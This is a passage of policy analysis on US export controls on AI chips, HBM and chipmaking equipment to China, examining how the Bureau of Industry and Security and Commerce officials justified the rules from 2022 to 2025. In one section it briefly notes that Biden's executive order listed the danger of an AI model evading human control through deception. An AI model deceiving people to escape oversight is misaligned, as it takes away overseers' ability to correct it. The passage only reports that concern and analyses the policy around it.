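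The listings may not hurt the toolmakers much. An ordinary listing mainly restricts what they can buy from American suppliers, and Rhodium wrote that they had spent years stockpiling parts and reducing their dependence on those suppliers. Foreign suppliers might still become more cautious, because BIS could later add a Footnote 5 designation.

BIS did not add CXMT, China's leading DRAM manufacturer, to the Entity List, although the company had openly planned to produce HBM2. CSIS attributed this to CXMT's large purchases of foreign equipment, which the equipment industry did not want to lose, and cited an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued against listing the company. BIS did list XMC, which CSIS described as Huawei's main partner for making HBM, but also created a licence exception that lets XMC buy equipment for older chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days in advance and confirm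 every year that XMC is not using the equipment for advanced chips. CSIS considered this exception a greater risk than the omission of CXMT. Both decisions are hard to reconcile with a policy of preventing China from making its own HBM, and they suggest that BIS was also trying to protect equipment sales.

### From finished chips to their parts

The H20 carries HBM3, a newer generation than the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Under the December rule, Nvidia could sell HBM3 in China as part of an H20, but Samsung could not sell the same memory to Huawei. BIS wrote that Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM and that it wanted to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". The difference in treatment fits that aim, whereas a control meant to keep fast memory out of Chinese data centres would have covered both sales. The difference also gave Nvidia an advantage over its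 Chinese competitors, as CSIS noted, although Nvidia had consistently opposed the controls.

BIS had restricted Chinese chip production from the start, but in 2024 it went further back along the supply chain:

| | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Limits on computing power and link speed | Limits on computing power and density | No change to the limits |
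| HBM sold separately | No country-wide limit | No country-wide limit | Bandwidth-density limit |
| Chipmaking machines | A few types, and supplies to advanced plants | More types | 24 further types, and many foreign-made machines |

An export control on parts works only while China can neither make them nor rely on stockpiles. Rhodium wrote in December 2024 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM2E, so Huawei would have to rely on memory it had already bought. Huawei had had time to buy a lot, because Reuters had reported in late July that HBM was a likely target. Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a large scale by early August, according to CSIS. When BIS issued the controls in December, it gave sellers almost another month to comply.

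Stockpiles eventually run out, but the threat of losing foreign supplies gives China a stronger reason to replace them with domestic ones. Rhodium judged that American controls had so far accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency, and described the new rules as a bet that the United States and its partners could gain enough time to widen their lead. *High-Bandwidth Memory*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in February 2026, argued that significant gaps in export policy were still helping China catch up in memory.

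## The reasons given in December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the December 2024 rule by discussing China's chip industry. It presented Chinese leaders' goal of making advanced chips domestically as a threat before it addressed how the chips might be used. Later in the preamble, it listed dangers from AI models, some of which also appear in President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

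### An "independent and controllable" chip industry

BIS began with the stated aims of China's leaders, who had stressed the importance of a self-sufficient chip industry and called chips critical to national security (89 FR 96790). For decades they had sought an industry that was "independent and controllable", which BIS took to mean fully under the government's control and not reliant on foreign suppliers. Chinese state media had called chips the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion, which the Communist Party aimed to use to build a world-class military by 2049.

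BIS did not cite a speech, plan or newspaper for any of this. Most of it is unsurprising, but the "main battlefield" remark would be more informative if readers knew who wrote it and in what context.

A country's wish to make its own chips is not a legal ground for an export control, so BIS had to connect it to one. The argument runs as follows (96792–93):

1. The Export Control Reform Act lets the United States restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security.
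2. China aims to have a world-class military by 2049.
3. An independent chip industry is "a critical factor" in whether China can achieve this.
4. The United States may therefore restrict the goods that China needs to build such an industry.

The weak point is the claim that independence is critical. BIS supported it mainly by citing military-civil fusion, arguing that if the armed forces can draw on whatever civilian companies make, a stronger chip industry means a stronger military. That shows only that the armed forces benefit from having advanced chips. Imported chips would serve them just as well as long as the supply continued, so independence mattered to them largely because the United States had begun to cut it off.

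BIS came close to saying that Chinese self-sufficiency is dangerous because it would defeat the chip controls. In 2022 it had objected to China's making advanced chips "indigenously" but had hardly explained why. Looking back at that rule in December 2024, it wrote that domestic production was "another means to obtain" advanced chips (96791). This version of the argument is more persuasive, because it gives anyone who accepts the chip controls a reason to accept controls on equipment too.

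Elsewhere, BIS went further and wrote that China was shaping the chip industry for its own advantage, and that this harmed American and allied "technology leadership". The earlier rules had treated American leadership as something to promote alongside the controls and to avoid undercutting. Presenting its loss as a harm caused by Chinese policy is close to Jake Sullivan's 2022 case for keeping as large a lead as possible. However, BIS made the remark at the end of a description of Chinese policy and did not use it in the legal argument.

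In its press release of 2 December, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the package two "primary objectives": to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair China's development of its own chip industry. BIS listed these separately, though it could have presented the second as a means to the first, since Chinese AI developers need chips.

By December 2024, BIS was treating China's self-sufficiency as a reason for control in itself, at least in the sense that it no longer needed to say what a particular Chinese chip would be used for. It still justified this by pointing to the armed forces, whereas a purely economic justification would not have needed steps 1 and 2.

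The 2049 date makes the reason very broad, because over 25 years almost any advanced industry, including shipbuilding, aviation and software, could contribute to a world-class military. BIS did not explain how to tell a critical factor from an ordinary one. The date does suit equipment controls better than 2027, the date of the Chinese military goals that BIS had cited in the October 2023 equipment rule. New chip plants could not make much difference by 2027, but a plant completed in the late 2020s could supply the armed forces for two decades before 2049.

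BIS also counted China's response to the earlier controls as part of the continuing threat. It wrote that China had reacted to the limits on equipment by supporting research, building more plants and funding its own equipment makers. A commenter on the 2022 rule had predicted this kind of reaction. If controls push China to build up its own industry, and that industry is a reason for further controls, BIS could use the same reason for almost any later rule. The reasoning may still be sound, because a government that believes in its original controls will want to keep them effective.

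### Why BIS listed 140 organisations

BIS had to justify each addition to the Entity List separately, so the companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), is a good place to see what self-sufficiency meant in practice. BIS gave these reasons for the 140 additions:

| Organisations | Reason |
|---|---|
| 110 | They help develop or make chips for military use |
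| 10 | They might help Huawei support China's goal of making advanced chips for military modernization |
| 7 | They are developing lithography technology with advanced plants that make chips for military use |
| 4 | They might divert American goods to listed organisations, including some with a significant role in military modernization |
| 3 | They help develop or make advanced chips, and chips for military use |
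| 3 | They help China acquire foreign chip companies and move them to China |
| 2 | They acquired or tried to acquire American tools that could support advanced production at listed organisations |
| 1 | It might become involved in developing or making advanced chips |

BIS mentioned the Chinese armed forces or military use for all but the last six. For 110 organisations, however, the whole explanation is one sentence, and BIS named no customer, contract or weapon. The group includes Beijing Sevenstar Flowmeter and Shandong Feiyuan Gas. A company that sells gas to chip plants is several steps from a weapon, because a plant has to use the gas to make chips and the armed forces then have to obtain them. BIS may have had evidence that it could not publish, but "military use" here seems to cover suppliers connected to the armed forces only through other companies.

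The three investors are JAC Capital, Wise Road Capital and Wingtech. BIS objected that they were helping China acquire foreign companies whose chipmaking was critical to the defence industries of the United States and its allies, to "help indigenize" production. Part of the danger to defence is that the United States and its allies would lose suppliers, whatever China did with them.

The single organisation in the last row is XMC, which BIS listed under its full name, Wuhan Xinxin. CSIS described it as Huawei's main partner for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS claimed only that there was a significant risk that XMC would become involved in advanced chips, and did not say who would use them. This is the clearest case of BIS treating self-sufficiency as a reason in itself.

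BIS described the additions and modifications as a whole in similarly loose terms. It wrote that all the organisations were involved with advanced chips or chipmaking equipment "and/or" had supported military-civil fusion, and that these activities were contrary to American interests. Read literally, this description could fit an organisation that only made chipmaking equipment in China.

BIS did not mention AI in its explanation of the December 2024 listings. In October 2023, it had justified listing Biren and Moore Threads by citing what AI chips could do. The 2024 listings are further evidence that US opposition to an independent Chinese chip industry no longer depended on the argument about AI, even if the two supported each other.

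### Large-scale AI models on the battlefield

BIS made its fullest case about AI while explaining the new rules on foreign-made equipment (96793). It began by calling the ability to make advanced chips "force-multiplying", a term it had used in the October 2023 equipment rule for the technologies that rule controlled (Federal Register, 2023). Advanced chips let designers fit more computing power into a small space, which BIS said the next generation of autonomous weapons would need. They also let operators combine more computing power in one system, which exascale supercomputers and advanced AI require.

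The remark about small spaces partly answers the commenter who had written that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips. This time BIS named a kind of weapon it thought would need advanced chips, but again gave no example.

BIS then discussed "large-scale AI models", a term it did not define. It wrote that their performance had improved strikingly, and that they could quickly review large volumes of information and condense it into points people could act on. According to BIS, this made them well suited to the battlefield and gave them "the potential to alter the nature of warfare".

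Smaller, specialised systems could handle several of the military uses that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed for frontier models in October 2023. The reason given in December 2024, summarising large volumes of reports and intercepted messages, fits frontier models better because large general-purpose models do this well.

Officers who can absorb information faster than their opponents have a real advantage, but BIS did not explain why this advantage would be large enough to alter the nature of warfare, or mention any armed force that used a model in this way. It also ignored the risk of errors, although a commander who trusts a false summary may be worse off than one who has none. BIS knew of this problem, because in September 2024 it had proposed asking American developers whether their models were reliable enough for the defence industry.

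BIS also returned to surveillance, which it had omitted from the 2023 section on frontier models. It wrote that large-scale models could use facial and voice recognition "to surveil minorities and political dissidents". This is a rather weak claim about large-scale models, because facial recognition does not need them. A more plausible concern, which BIS did not raise, is that a large model could help the police combine recordings, messages and records of a person's movements.

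### Running models as well as training them

BIS had justified the October 2023 chip thresholds by what the chips could do in training. In December 2024 it also cited inference, which means running a trained model. It wrote that the old definition of advanced DRAM had missed HBM, which was "crucial to frontier AI training and inference" (96798). It also called HBM critical to both "at scale" (96799).

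The addition makes sense given what BIS feared. An army that uses a model to process battlefield reports is running the model rather than training it, so the 2023 emphasis on training didn't suit such uses well.

But BIS left HBM uncontrolled once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, because it considered the existing controls on the finished product "sufficient" to address its concerns (96800). Those controls set no limit on memory speed, which is why Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. They were therefore not sufficient if inference was a serious concern.

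Elsewhere BIS mentioned only training. It said exporters could not use the licence exceptions for less powerful AI chips to ship HBM because buyers might divert the memory to products of concern for "advanced AI model training" (96800). The two references to inference therefore look more like an updated description of what the memory does than a deliberate change in what BIS wanted to prevent.

The stated purpose of the HBM control does not depend on the distinction. BIS wanted to slow China's production of its own AI chips, and a chip without HBM is much less useful for either task.

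### The dangers in Biden's order

BIS gave two lists of what AI could do, one in its introduction to the HBM control (96792) and the other in the passage on large-scale models. Both overlap with the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register had published thirteen months earlier:

| Danger | Biden's order | HBM passage | Large-scale models passage |
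|---|---|---|---|
| Making weapons of mass destruction easier to develop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evading human control | Yes | No | No |
| Tools with more autonomy | No | No | Yes |
| Surveillance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military and intelligence uses | No | Yes | Yes |

BIS used two of Biden's three examples in nearly the same words. His order described a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the HBM passage, BIS wrote that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Both texts use the phrase "powerful offensive cyber operations". Officials almost certainly worked from the order or from a text based on it, such as BIS's own proposal of September 2024.

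BIS made small changes that broadened the claims. It dropped "substantially", so a model that helped a non-expert only a little would also fit the description. It also dropped Biden's explanation that a model would support cyber attacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically. The sentence in the HBM passage refers to supercomputing as well as AI models, although a supercomputer is of little use to a non-expert.

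In the passage on large-scale models, BIS wrote of "diffusing dangerous capabilities", meaning spreading them to people who now lack them. This concern was new in the chip rules. In 2023, BIS had feared that AI would improve the Chinese state's weapons.

BIS did not include Biden's remaining example, a model that evades human control by deception. The closest it came was to say that models could threaten security by "developing tools with increasingly autonomous capabilities relevant to national security applications". BIS probably meant something like the autonomous weapons it had mentioned in the previous paragraph. Greater autonomy need not mean a loss of human control, since a drone that chooses its own route may still do exactly what its owner wants. It is possible that the remark is an edited version of Biden's example, because it follows the points about weapons, as the danger of losing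 control does in his order. BIS seems to have given the remark little weight, since it left it out when it repeated most of the list in the press release.

BIS knew about the danger of losing control when it left it out of the December reasons, because it had copied that danger word for word into its September proposal. The danger would have been harder to use in an export control on China, because BIS would have had to argue that Chinese developers were more likely than American ones to lose control of a model, or that the world would be safer with fewer companies building such models. BIS had never made either argument in the chip rules.

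The term "dual-use foundation model" does not appear in the preamble to the December 2024 rule or in BIS's explanation of the companion Entity List rule. "Dual-use" appears in the preamble only in the names of an international export-control agreement and its list of goods. "Frontier" appears once, in the phrase about training and inference. Otherwise, BIS wrote of "advanced AI models" and "large-scale AI models", apparently meaning the same thing by both.

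The term's absence in December 2024 is poor evidence that BIS had dropped the concern, because BIS was relying on more of the idea than before. In October 2023 it used the term but listed only military dangers. In December 2024 it listed two of the dangers that define the term in Biden's order.

### Which reasons are about China

Some of the reasons depend on who has the model, and others do not. The military reason clearly does. The United States does not object to its own forces or its allies making better battlefield decisions, so the danger is that China would have that ability. The danger of surveillance depends on how a government treats its people, and BIS could point to its findings on Xinjiang. The argument about self-sufficiency also depends on China's policies and on the rivalry between the two countries.

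By contrast, a model that helps amateurs make a chemical weapon is equally dangerous wherever it is developed. A control on China would reduce this danger only if Chinese developers were likely to let such a model spread and nobody elsewhere released an equally capable one. The first condition is plausible, since by December 2024 Alibaba was publishing the weights of large models, which anyone could download and modify. But the American company Meta was doing the same. BIS did not discuss the publication of weights or compare the safeguards of Chinese and American developers.

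In September 2024, BIS proposed reporting rules for American developers that would not have limited the chips they could buy. For Chinese companies, BIS responded to some of the same dangers by withholding the hardware. The military reason explains this difference, since the United States wants its own defence industry to have advanced AI models, but the danger from non-experts does not explain it.

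BIS cited both powerful offensive cyber operations, which suggest a state attacker, and a lower barrier to developing cyberweapons, which suggests criminals or small groups. Only the threat from states is a reason to single out China.

BIS's legal basis for the HBM control also rests on the reasons about China. BIS cited two purposes from the Export Control Reform Act, which were limiting the military potential of other countries and carrying out American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. It did not cite the purpose of preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, although it had quoted that purpose on the previous page when summarizing the 2022 rule. That would have been the natural purpose to cite for a danger from non-experts. The two that BIS cited fit that danger less well, because a terrorist group is not a country with military potential and helping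 one is not a form of surveillance.

BIS also did not extend the HBM control to all 43 countries it had added to the chip controls in October 2023. An exporter can generally ship HBM to a Saudi company without a licence, but not to the Saudi subsidiary of a Chinese company. One practical explanation is that few companies in those countries could package HBM into an AI chip. Still, if BIS had mainly wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading, it would have had less reason to base the licence requirement on who owns the Saudi buyer.

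## What Gina Raimondo and her colleagues said in public

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's secretary of commerce, oversaw the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when it issued the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024. In her written statements she gave much the same military reasons as BIS. When she spoke to reporters and conference audiences, she was more likely to describe AI itself as something China should not have, or to say that the United States had to stay ahead. These remarks are less precise than the rules' preambles, and news organisations often printed only part of what she said. But when she answered questions, she did not have to fit her reasons to the purposes in the Export Control Reform Act, as BIS did in its preambles.

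### The release of the October 2023 rules

In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release of 17 October 2023, Raimondo said the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications" and confronted the threat from military-civil fusion. Neither she nor Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, mentioned AI. Only Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary, did, saying it could multiply forces "for humanitarian good" as well as for repression. The release includes no statement from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser.

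BIS listed uses of AI further down the release, much as it had in October 2022. It left out frontier models and the longer list of uses in warfare that it had just put in the chip rule. If BIS had considered frontier models a new reason for the controls, the press release would have been an obvious place to announce it.

Raimondo said more about AI on a call with reporters. Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* quotes her describing the goal as "the same goal that has always been", which was to limit China's access to "advanced semiconductors that could fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". The quoted words cover any AI breakthrough, including one in medicine, but Axios seems to have cut off a military qualification. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* later paraphrased the announcement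 as referring to breakthroughs in AI and "computers deemed critical to Chinese military operations". The qualification may have applied only to the computers.

Her other remarks that day were also mostly about the military. She said AI could bring huge benefits to society but also do "tremendous and profound harm if in the wrong hands and in the wrong militaries". Toh and Tausche (2023), in *US escalates tech battle by cutting China off from AI chips*, reported that she called the administration "laser-focused" on slowing the advance of China's military. She denied that the controls were meant to impair China's economic growth. Boak (2023), in *Biden’s chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions*, quoted her as saying that the controls protected technologies with "clear national security or human rights implications". Raimondo therefore still cited human rights on the day BIS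 left surveillance out of its explanation of frontier models.

Axios reported that officials expected to update the rules at least once a year. According to Toh and Tausche, officials suggested that technological developments since 2022 had made the first update necessary. Estevez explained this more fully in an interview on 14 January 2025, which CSIS published as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He recalled that the 2022 rule came before the "explosion of ChatGPT" and that almost nobody on his team had made a chip. He then spent time with people who built large language models at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and with chip designers such as Nvidia, and BIS realised that it "had the parameter wrong".

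Estevez's account supports Raimondo's claim that the goal had not changed, because it describes officials as only learning to measure what they already wanted to restrict. But he was looking back on his own work in his last days in office and had a strong incentive to present it as consistent.

### The Reagan National Defense Forum

On 1 December 2023 Raimondo told National Public Radio that the United States had an offensive strategy and a defensive one, according to the transcript in KBIA's *Sec. Gina Raimando on the role of commerce in supporting national security* (2023). The offense was the CHIPS Act, which would help the country "keep our lead on semiconductors and artificial intelligence". The defense was denying China certain chips, equipment and AI technology, because "they're going to use it to advance their military against us". She accepted that China had a sovereign right to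 build up its armed forces, but said the United States had an equal right to obstruct it. BIS had made the same division in its preambles.

The next day she blurred the division at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of lawmakers, military commanders and defence companies in Simi Valley, California. The United States was a couple of years ahead of China, she said in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023), and "we cannot let them catch up". She continued: "So we're gonna deny them our most cutting edge technology." With the word "so", she made keeping that lead a reason for the controls. Sullivan had argued much the same in September 2022, but BIS had avoided saying it in the chip rule less than seven weeks before the forum.

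Raimondo also gave military reasons. She said that in the wrong hands, supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips were "as deadly as any weapon that we could provide". In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2023), she warned that if the controls did not go far enough, China would get the technology and "do nuclear simulation or whatever they want". BIS had already cited nuclear simulation in its 2022 argument about supercomputers.

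Raimondo was the first commerce secretary the forum had hosted, according to the Reagan Forum's *The Honorable Gina M. Raimondo* (2023), and she was there partly to ask for money. She said BIS's budget, about $200 million, was no larger than it had been a decade earlier. An official seeking enforcement money from Congress has an incentive to make the threat sound large, and Raimondo called it "the biggest threat we've ever had".

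By then, Nvidia had designed the H20 and two other chips to fit just under the October 2023 limits. Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line that enables them to do AI", she would "control it the very next day". Martin (2023) reported the remark for Bloomberg in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*. The remark is her bluntest description of AI as the target, and she did not limit it to military uses.

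The chip rule did not go nearly that far, since BIS had exempted most gaming cards and left weaker data-centre chips uncontrolled. Raimondo presumably meant chips good enough for serious AI work, but BIS had tried to define exactly that category with numbers.

Raimondo seemed to want to drop numerical limits altogether. Fierce Sensors quoted her as saying that when the government draws a line, companies "engineer around the line", and that the two sides should instead agree on a goal such as "no AI special sauce in your chip". This would close the kind of gap that Nvidia used with the H20. But exporters have to know before shipping whether a product needs a licence, and they could not tell from a data sheet whether a chip contains "special sauce". BIS could act quickly, since the government had told Nvidia in October 2023 that the new licence requirement applied to its main products immediately.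 It did not stop the H20 this way while Raimondo was in office.

At the forum, Raimondo also conceded a commenter's point about research spending that BIS had not answered in the chip rule. She said that controls that go too far deny companies revenue they need to keep innovating, and that the loss achieves nothing if China buys the same technology from the Germans, Dutch, Japanese or Koreans. She was less sympathetic about the short-term loss of sales, and said "Such is life" to the chip executives in the audience who had been "a little cranky" about it.

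### "Frontier models" nine days later

On 11 December 2023 Raimondo described the restrictions much more narrowly. She told Reuters, in an interview carried by Cyprus Mail (2023), that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most AI chips would have commercial uses. She said the company could not sell the most powerful ones, "which would enable China to train their frontier models".

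This is hard to reconcile with a promise to control any chip that lets China "do AI". She may have been more careful in an interview about a particular company's products, and she had spoken to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week earlier. She told Bloomberg the same day that her department was examining "every spec of every new chip", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia’s AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023). But she said the purpose was to make sure that the chips did not violate the controls, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with them.

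Raimondo came closest to the wording of the chip rule in the Reuters remark. BIS had objected to frontier models because of their potential in warfare, but Raimondo objected to China's training them without saying, at least in the words Reuters printed, what China would do with them. She also contrasted chips for frontier models with chips for commercial applications, although companies build frontier models mainly to sell, and ChatGPT was already the best-known example.

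Raimondo's public explanation was also simpler than the one in the rule. CSET pointed out that the rule covered many chips besides those needed to train frontier models.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

On 26 January 2024, three days before BIS published its proposal on cloud customers, Raimondo spoke in Washington at the launch of a Stanford report on new technologies. She said American cloud companies would have to tell the government whenever a foreign customer "uses their cloud to train a large language model", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

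She overstated the proposal. BIS planned to require reports only on models that met certain technical conditions and could help hackers, so it would not have required a report on a small language model for answering customers' emails.

Raimondo named no country at the event, but in an interview with Reuters, published in iTnews Asia's *US to propose 'know your customer' requirements for cloud providers*, she said the United States could not have "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" training models on its clouds. She also connected the plan to the chip controls, saying that the restricted chips were in American data centres, so the government had to think about "closing down that avenue". BIS had based the proposal on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, and readers of its text might not have realised that it was also meant to close a gap in the export controls.

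Raimondo's remarks fit both aims that CSET had seen in BIS's earlier question about cloud computing: keeping restricted chips from Chinese companies and monitoring large models, whoever built them. She did not commit to what the government would do with the information providers reported, saying, "It depends on what we find."

That Friday Raimondo also called it "very dangerous" for AI models to reach non-state actors or countries that were not allies, Fortune (2024) reported. BIS did not include the danger of AI helping non-experts among its reasons for the chip controls until ten months later. Raimondo more likely drew on Biden's executive order, which had already described that danger and told her department to write the cloud proposal.

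When Raimondo returned to the subject of chips, she again focused on China's military. On 11 March 2024, during a trade mission to the Philippines and Thailand, reporters in Manila asked whether the United States would add restrictions. She replied that the country could not let China have America's most sophisticated technology "for their military advancement", and would do "whatever it takes". Calonzo and Heijmans (2024), in *U.S. will ‘do whatever it takes’ to curb China’s access*, added that her department was constantly checking whether China could use American chips and AI for its military. In early 2024, at least, she raised the concern about misuse by anyone when discussing clouds and models, and still defended the chip controls on military grounds.

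### The release of the December 2024 rule

Raimondo briefed reporters on Sunday 1 December 2024, the day before the rule came out. She called the measures the strongest the United States had ever enacted to degrade China's ability to make "the most advanced chips that they're using in their military modernization", according to RNZ (2024). By saying "they're using", she claimed that the chips were already in military use. BIS argued in the rule that chipmaking was critical to China's military plans, but gave no example of an advanced Chinese chip in a weapon.

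She also described the controls as "groundbreaking and sweeping", Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. In the press release she called them the culmination of a "targeted approach". Both descriptions are partly true, since BIS restricted a limited class of technology but applied the restrictions to all of China and many foreign manufacturers. The "sweeping" description suits an administration that wanted credit for toughness. Raimondo told reporters that her department had been "the most aggressive of any in using export controls to keep America safe", according to Axios (2024).

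In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release, Raimondo said the package was meant to make it harder for China to "indigenize the production of advanced technologies" that threatened American security. She did not mention AI, though BIS listed slowing China's advanced AI as one of the package's two main objectives. Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, was more direct about self-sufficiency. He said the Entity List additions were meant to stop Chinese companies from using American technology to "indigenously produce advanced semiconductors", and only then connected this to the armed forces, weapons of mass destruction and human rights.

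Sullivan, who contributed a statement this time, said the United States would "proactively and aggressively safeguard our world-leading technologies" so that adversaries could not use them to undermine its security. He did not mention China or AI, or repeat his 2022 call for the largest possible lead. Estevez came closest to that idea, saying "we must ensure that we stay ahead of the PRC". He also claimed that earlier controls had hindered China's ability to produce AI capabilities that affected American security.

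Officials did not always describe the rule accurately. A reporter asked how many Huawei-linked organisations BIS had left off the list, and a senior official replied that BIS had not focused on links to any particular company. Hawkins (2024) pointed out in *U.S. tightens curbs on China’s access to AI memory, chip tools* that BIS had cited the risk of helping Huawei as its reason for some of the additions.

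### Whether holding China back could work

Three weeks later Raimondo seemed to dismiss the policy she had just strengthened, telling the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." Ward and Fitch also quoted her in *Raimondo* (2024) as saying that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls". Asia Financial reported that she compared the controls to speed bumps and said that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead. A year earlier she had said the United States could not let China catch up, and had presented export controls as the way to prevent it.

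Estevez had to explain the remark at CSIS. He said that Raimondo was stressing the importance of spending on American chipmaking, and that BIS had no stronger advocate. He called export controls "absolutely necessary" but not sufficient, and compared his job to running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him. In Marketplace's *Outgoing Commerce chief* (2025), an interview from the same day, Raimondo again said the only way to win was to "out-innovate them".

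Their explanation is reasonable if the aim is to stay ahead of China, because slowing China helps the United States even if the controls never stop it. Delay is worth less if the aim is to keep a capability from the Chinese armed forces altogether, because they will eventually get it. A few years could matter a great deal for a conflict over Taiwan in 2027, the date BIS implied in its October 2023 equipment rule, but would matter much less to the goal of a world-class military by 2049, which BIS cited in December 2024.

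Estevez claimed only to be delaying China. He asked, "Will we stop the PRC from developing models?" and answered no. His interviewer, Gregory Allen of CSIS, offered some evidence that the controls had slowed China. He said the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had called them his greatest challenge, ahead of money and staff. The DeepSeek evidence is mixed, because Allen also said the company had trained a competitive model on H800s, the chips that the 2022 rule had missed. Allen also repeated hearsay, from someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers, that only 20 per cent of the AI chips SMIC made for Huawei were usable.

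### Estevez on the three rules

Estevez made the broadest claim about AI of any official. He said the controls on chips and equipment had "all been about impeding the PRC's ability to build the large-language models" that could threaten the United States and its allies. The National (2025) also reported the remark. (CSIS's transcript misdates the event to 2024.) But BIS had not mentioned language models in October 2022, and Estevez acknowledged that ChatGPT came later. His claim describes the 2023 and 2024 rules better than the 2022 rule, although that rule did restrict the chips developers needed for such models.

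He explained the threat mainly in military terms, saying that AI could improve command, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare. He added that "the next generations of models", and expressly not existing ones, would help with cyber warfare and biological development. BIS had not made that distinction in the December rule, where it wrote only that AI models "could" have such effects.

Critics also argued that the controls were speeding up China's drive to make its own chips. Estevez replied that China had chosen that path long before, in its 2015 industrial plan, and that "there's really nothing that we're doing that's expediting that path". This defence fits the rule less well, because BIS had written six weeks earlier that China was responding to the equipment limits by building up its own industry.

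In the same exchange he joked that he would rather China spent its money on a chip industry than on missiles. The remark does not fit easily with BIS's argument that an independent chip industry was critical to China's military plans.

A Politico reporter asked whether economic competition was also a reason. Estevez acknowledged that economic and national security overlap, but said that the Export Control Reform Act gave him authority over national security and that he was not trying to stifle competition. He still cited military-civil fusion as the concern in another Bureau of Industry and Security release that month. Raimondo was less guarded when she introduced new worldwide rules on AI chips on 13 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported her as saying that the United States led the world in AI and chip design and that "it's critical that we keep it that way".

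### AI, military AI and artificial general intelligence

Raimondo's reported words differ by occasion in what she named as the target or the reason:

| Date | Occasion | AI | Military use | Staying ahead, as a reason for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Written statement | No | Yes | No |
| 17 October 2023 | Call with reporters | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 December 2023 | Radio interview | Yes | Yes | No |
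| 2 December 2023 | Reagan forum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 11 December 2023 | Reuters interview | Yes | No | No |
| 26 January 2024 | Remarks on clouds | Yes | No | No |
| 11 March 2024 | Manila | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1–2 December 2024 | Briefing and written statement | No | Yes | No |
| 13 January 2025 | Call on worldwide AI chip rules | Yes | No | Yes |

Both of Raimondo's written statements give only military reasons, as one would expect if lawyers and press officers had checked them against the rules. When her remarks gave no military reason, she may have wanted to stop Chinese AI in general, or she may have left out a reason she had given many times before. The second explanation is more plausible for December 2023, because she had spoken of China's armed forces only days earlier.

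In practice, the two readings lead to nearly the same control, because BIS treated civilian and military buyers in China alike on the grounds of military-civil fusion. "Enables them to do AI" is a careless statement of the law, but it is a better description of what the chip limits measure than "military applications."

In none of these remarks did Raimondo mention artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) or give a date by which China might build a dangerous model. The closest she came to a date was saying that the United States was a couple of years ahead, and she did not say what would happen if China caught up.

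## How the reasons were used after January 2025

President Trump's administration left most of the 2023 and 2024 limits in the regulations but changed how readily it would license sales above them. It justified selling to China as a way to support American jobs, the strength of the American technology industry and American leadership in AI. When it added restrictions, it cited weapons and cyber attacks, as the Biden administration had.

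### The worldwide rule and its withdrawal

On 15 January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which extended chip licensing to the whole world, capped how many chips most countries could buy, and controlled the weights of certain AI models. The aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the same firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. It did not remove the text,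 including the control on model weights, until November 2026.

### The H20 and the "American technology stack"

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. Nvidia told investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China.

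Supercomputer use was one of the reasons from 2022. The H20 is poorly suited to simulating nuclear explosions because it does very little 64-bit arithmetic. But the supercomputer control also has a 32-bit threshold of 200 petaflops, which about 4,500 H20s would reach at about 44 trillion operations per second each. "Supercomputer" could therefore have meant a large AI cluster, and the features the government singled out, memory and links between chips, are the ones that make the H20 good at running AI models.

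*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the government reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. BIS published neither decision as a rule, so neither has a preamble. Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, gave a reason on CNBC in July, saying that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to the American technology stack, meaning American chips and the software written for them.

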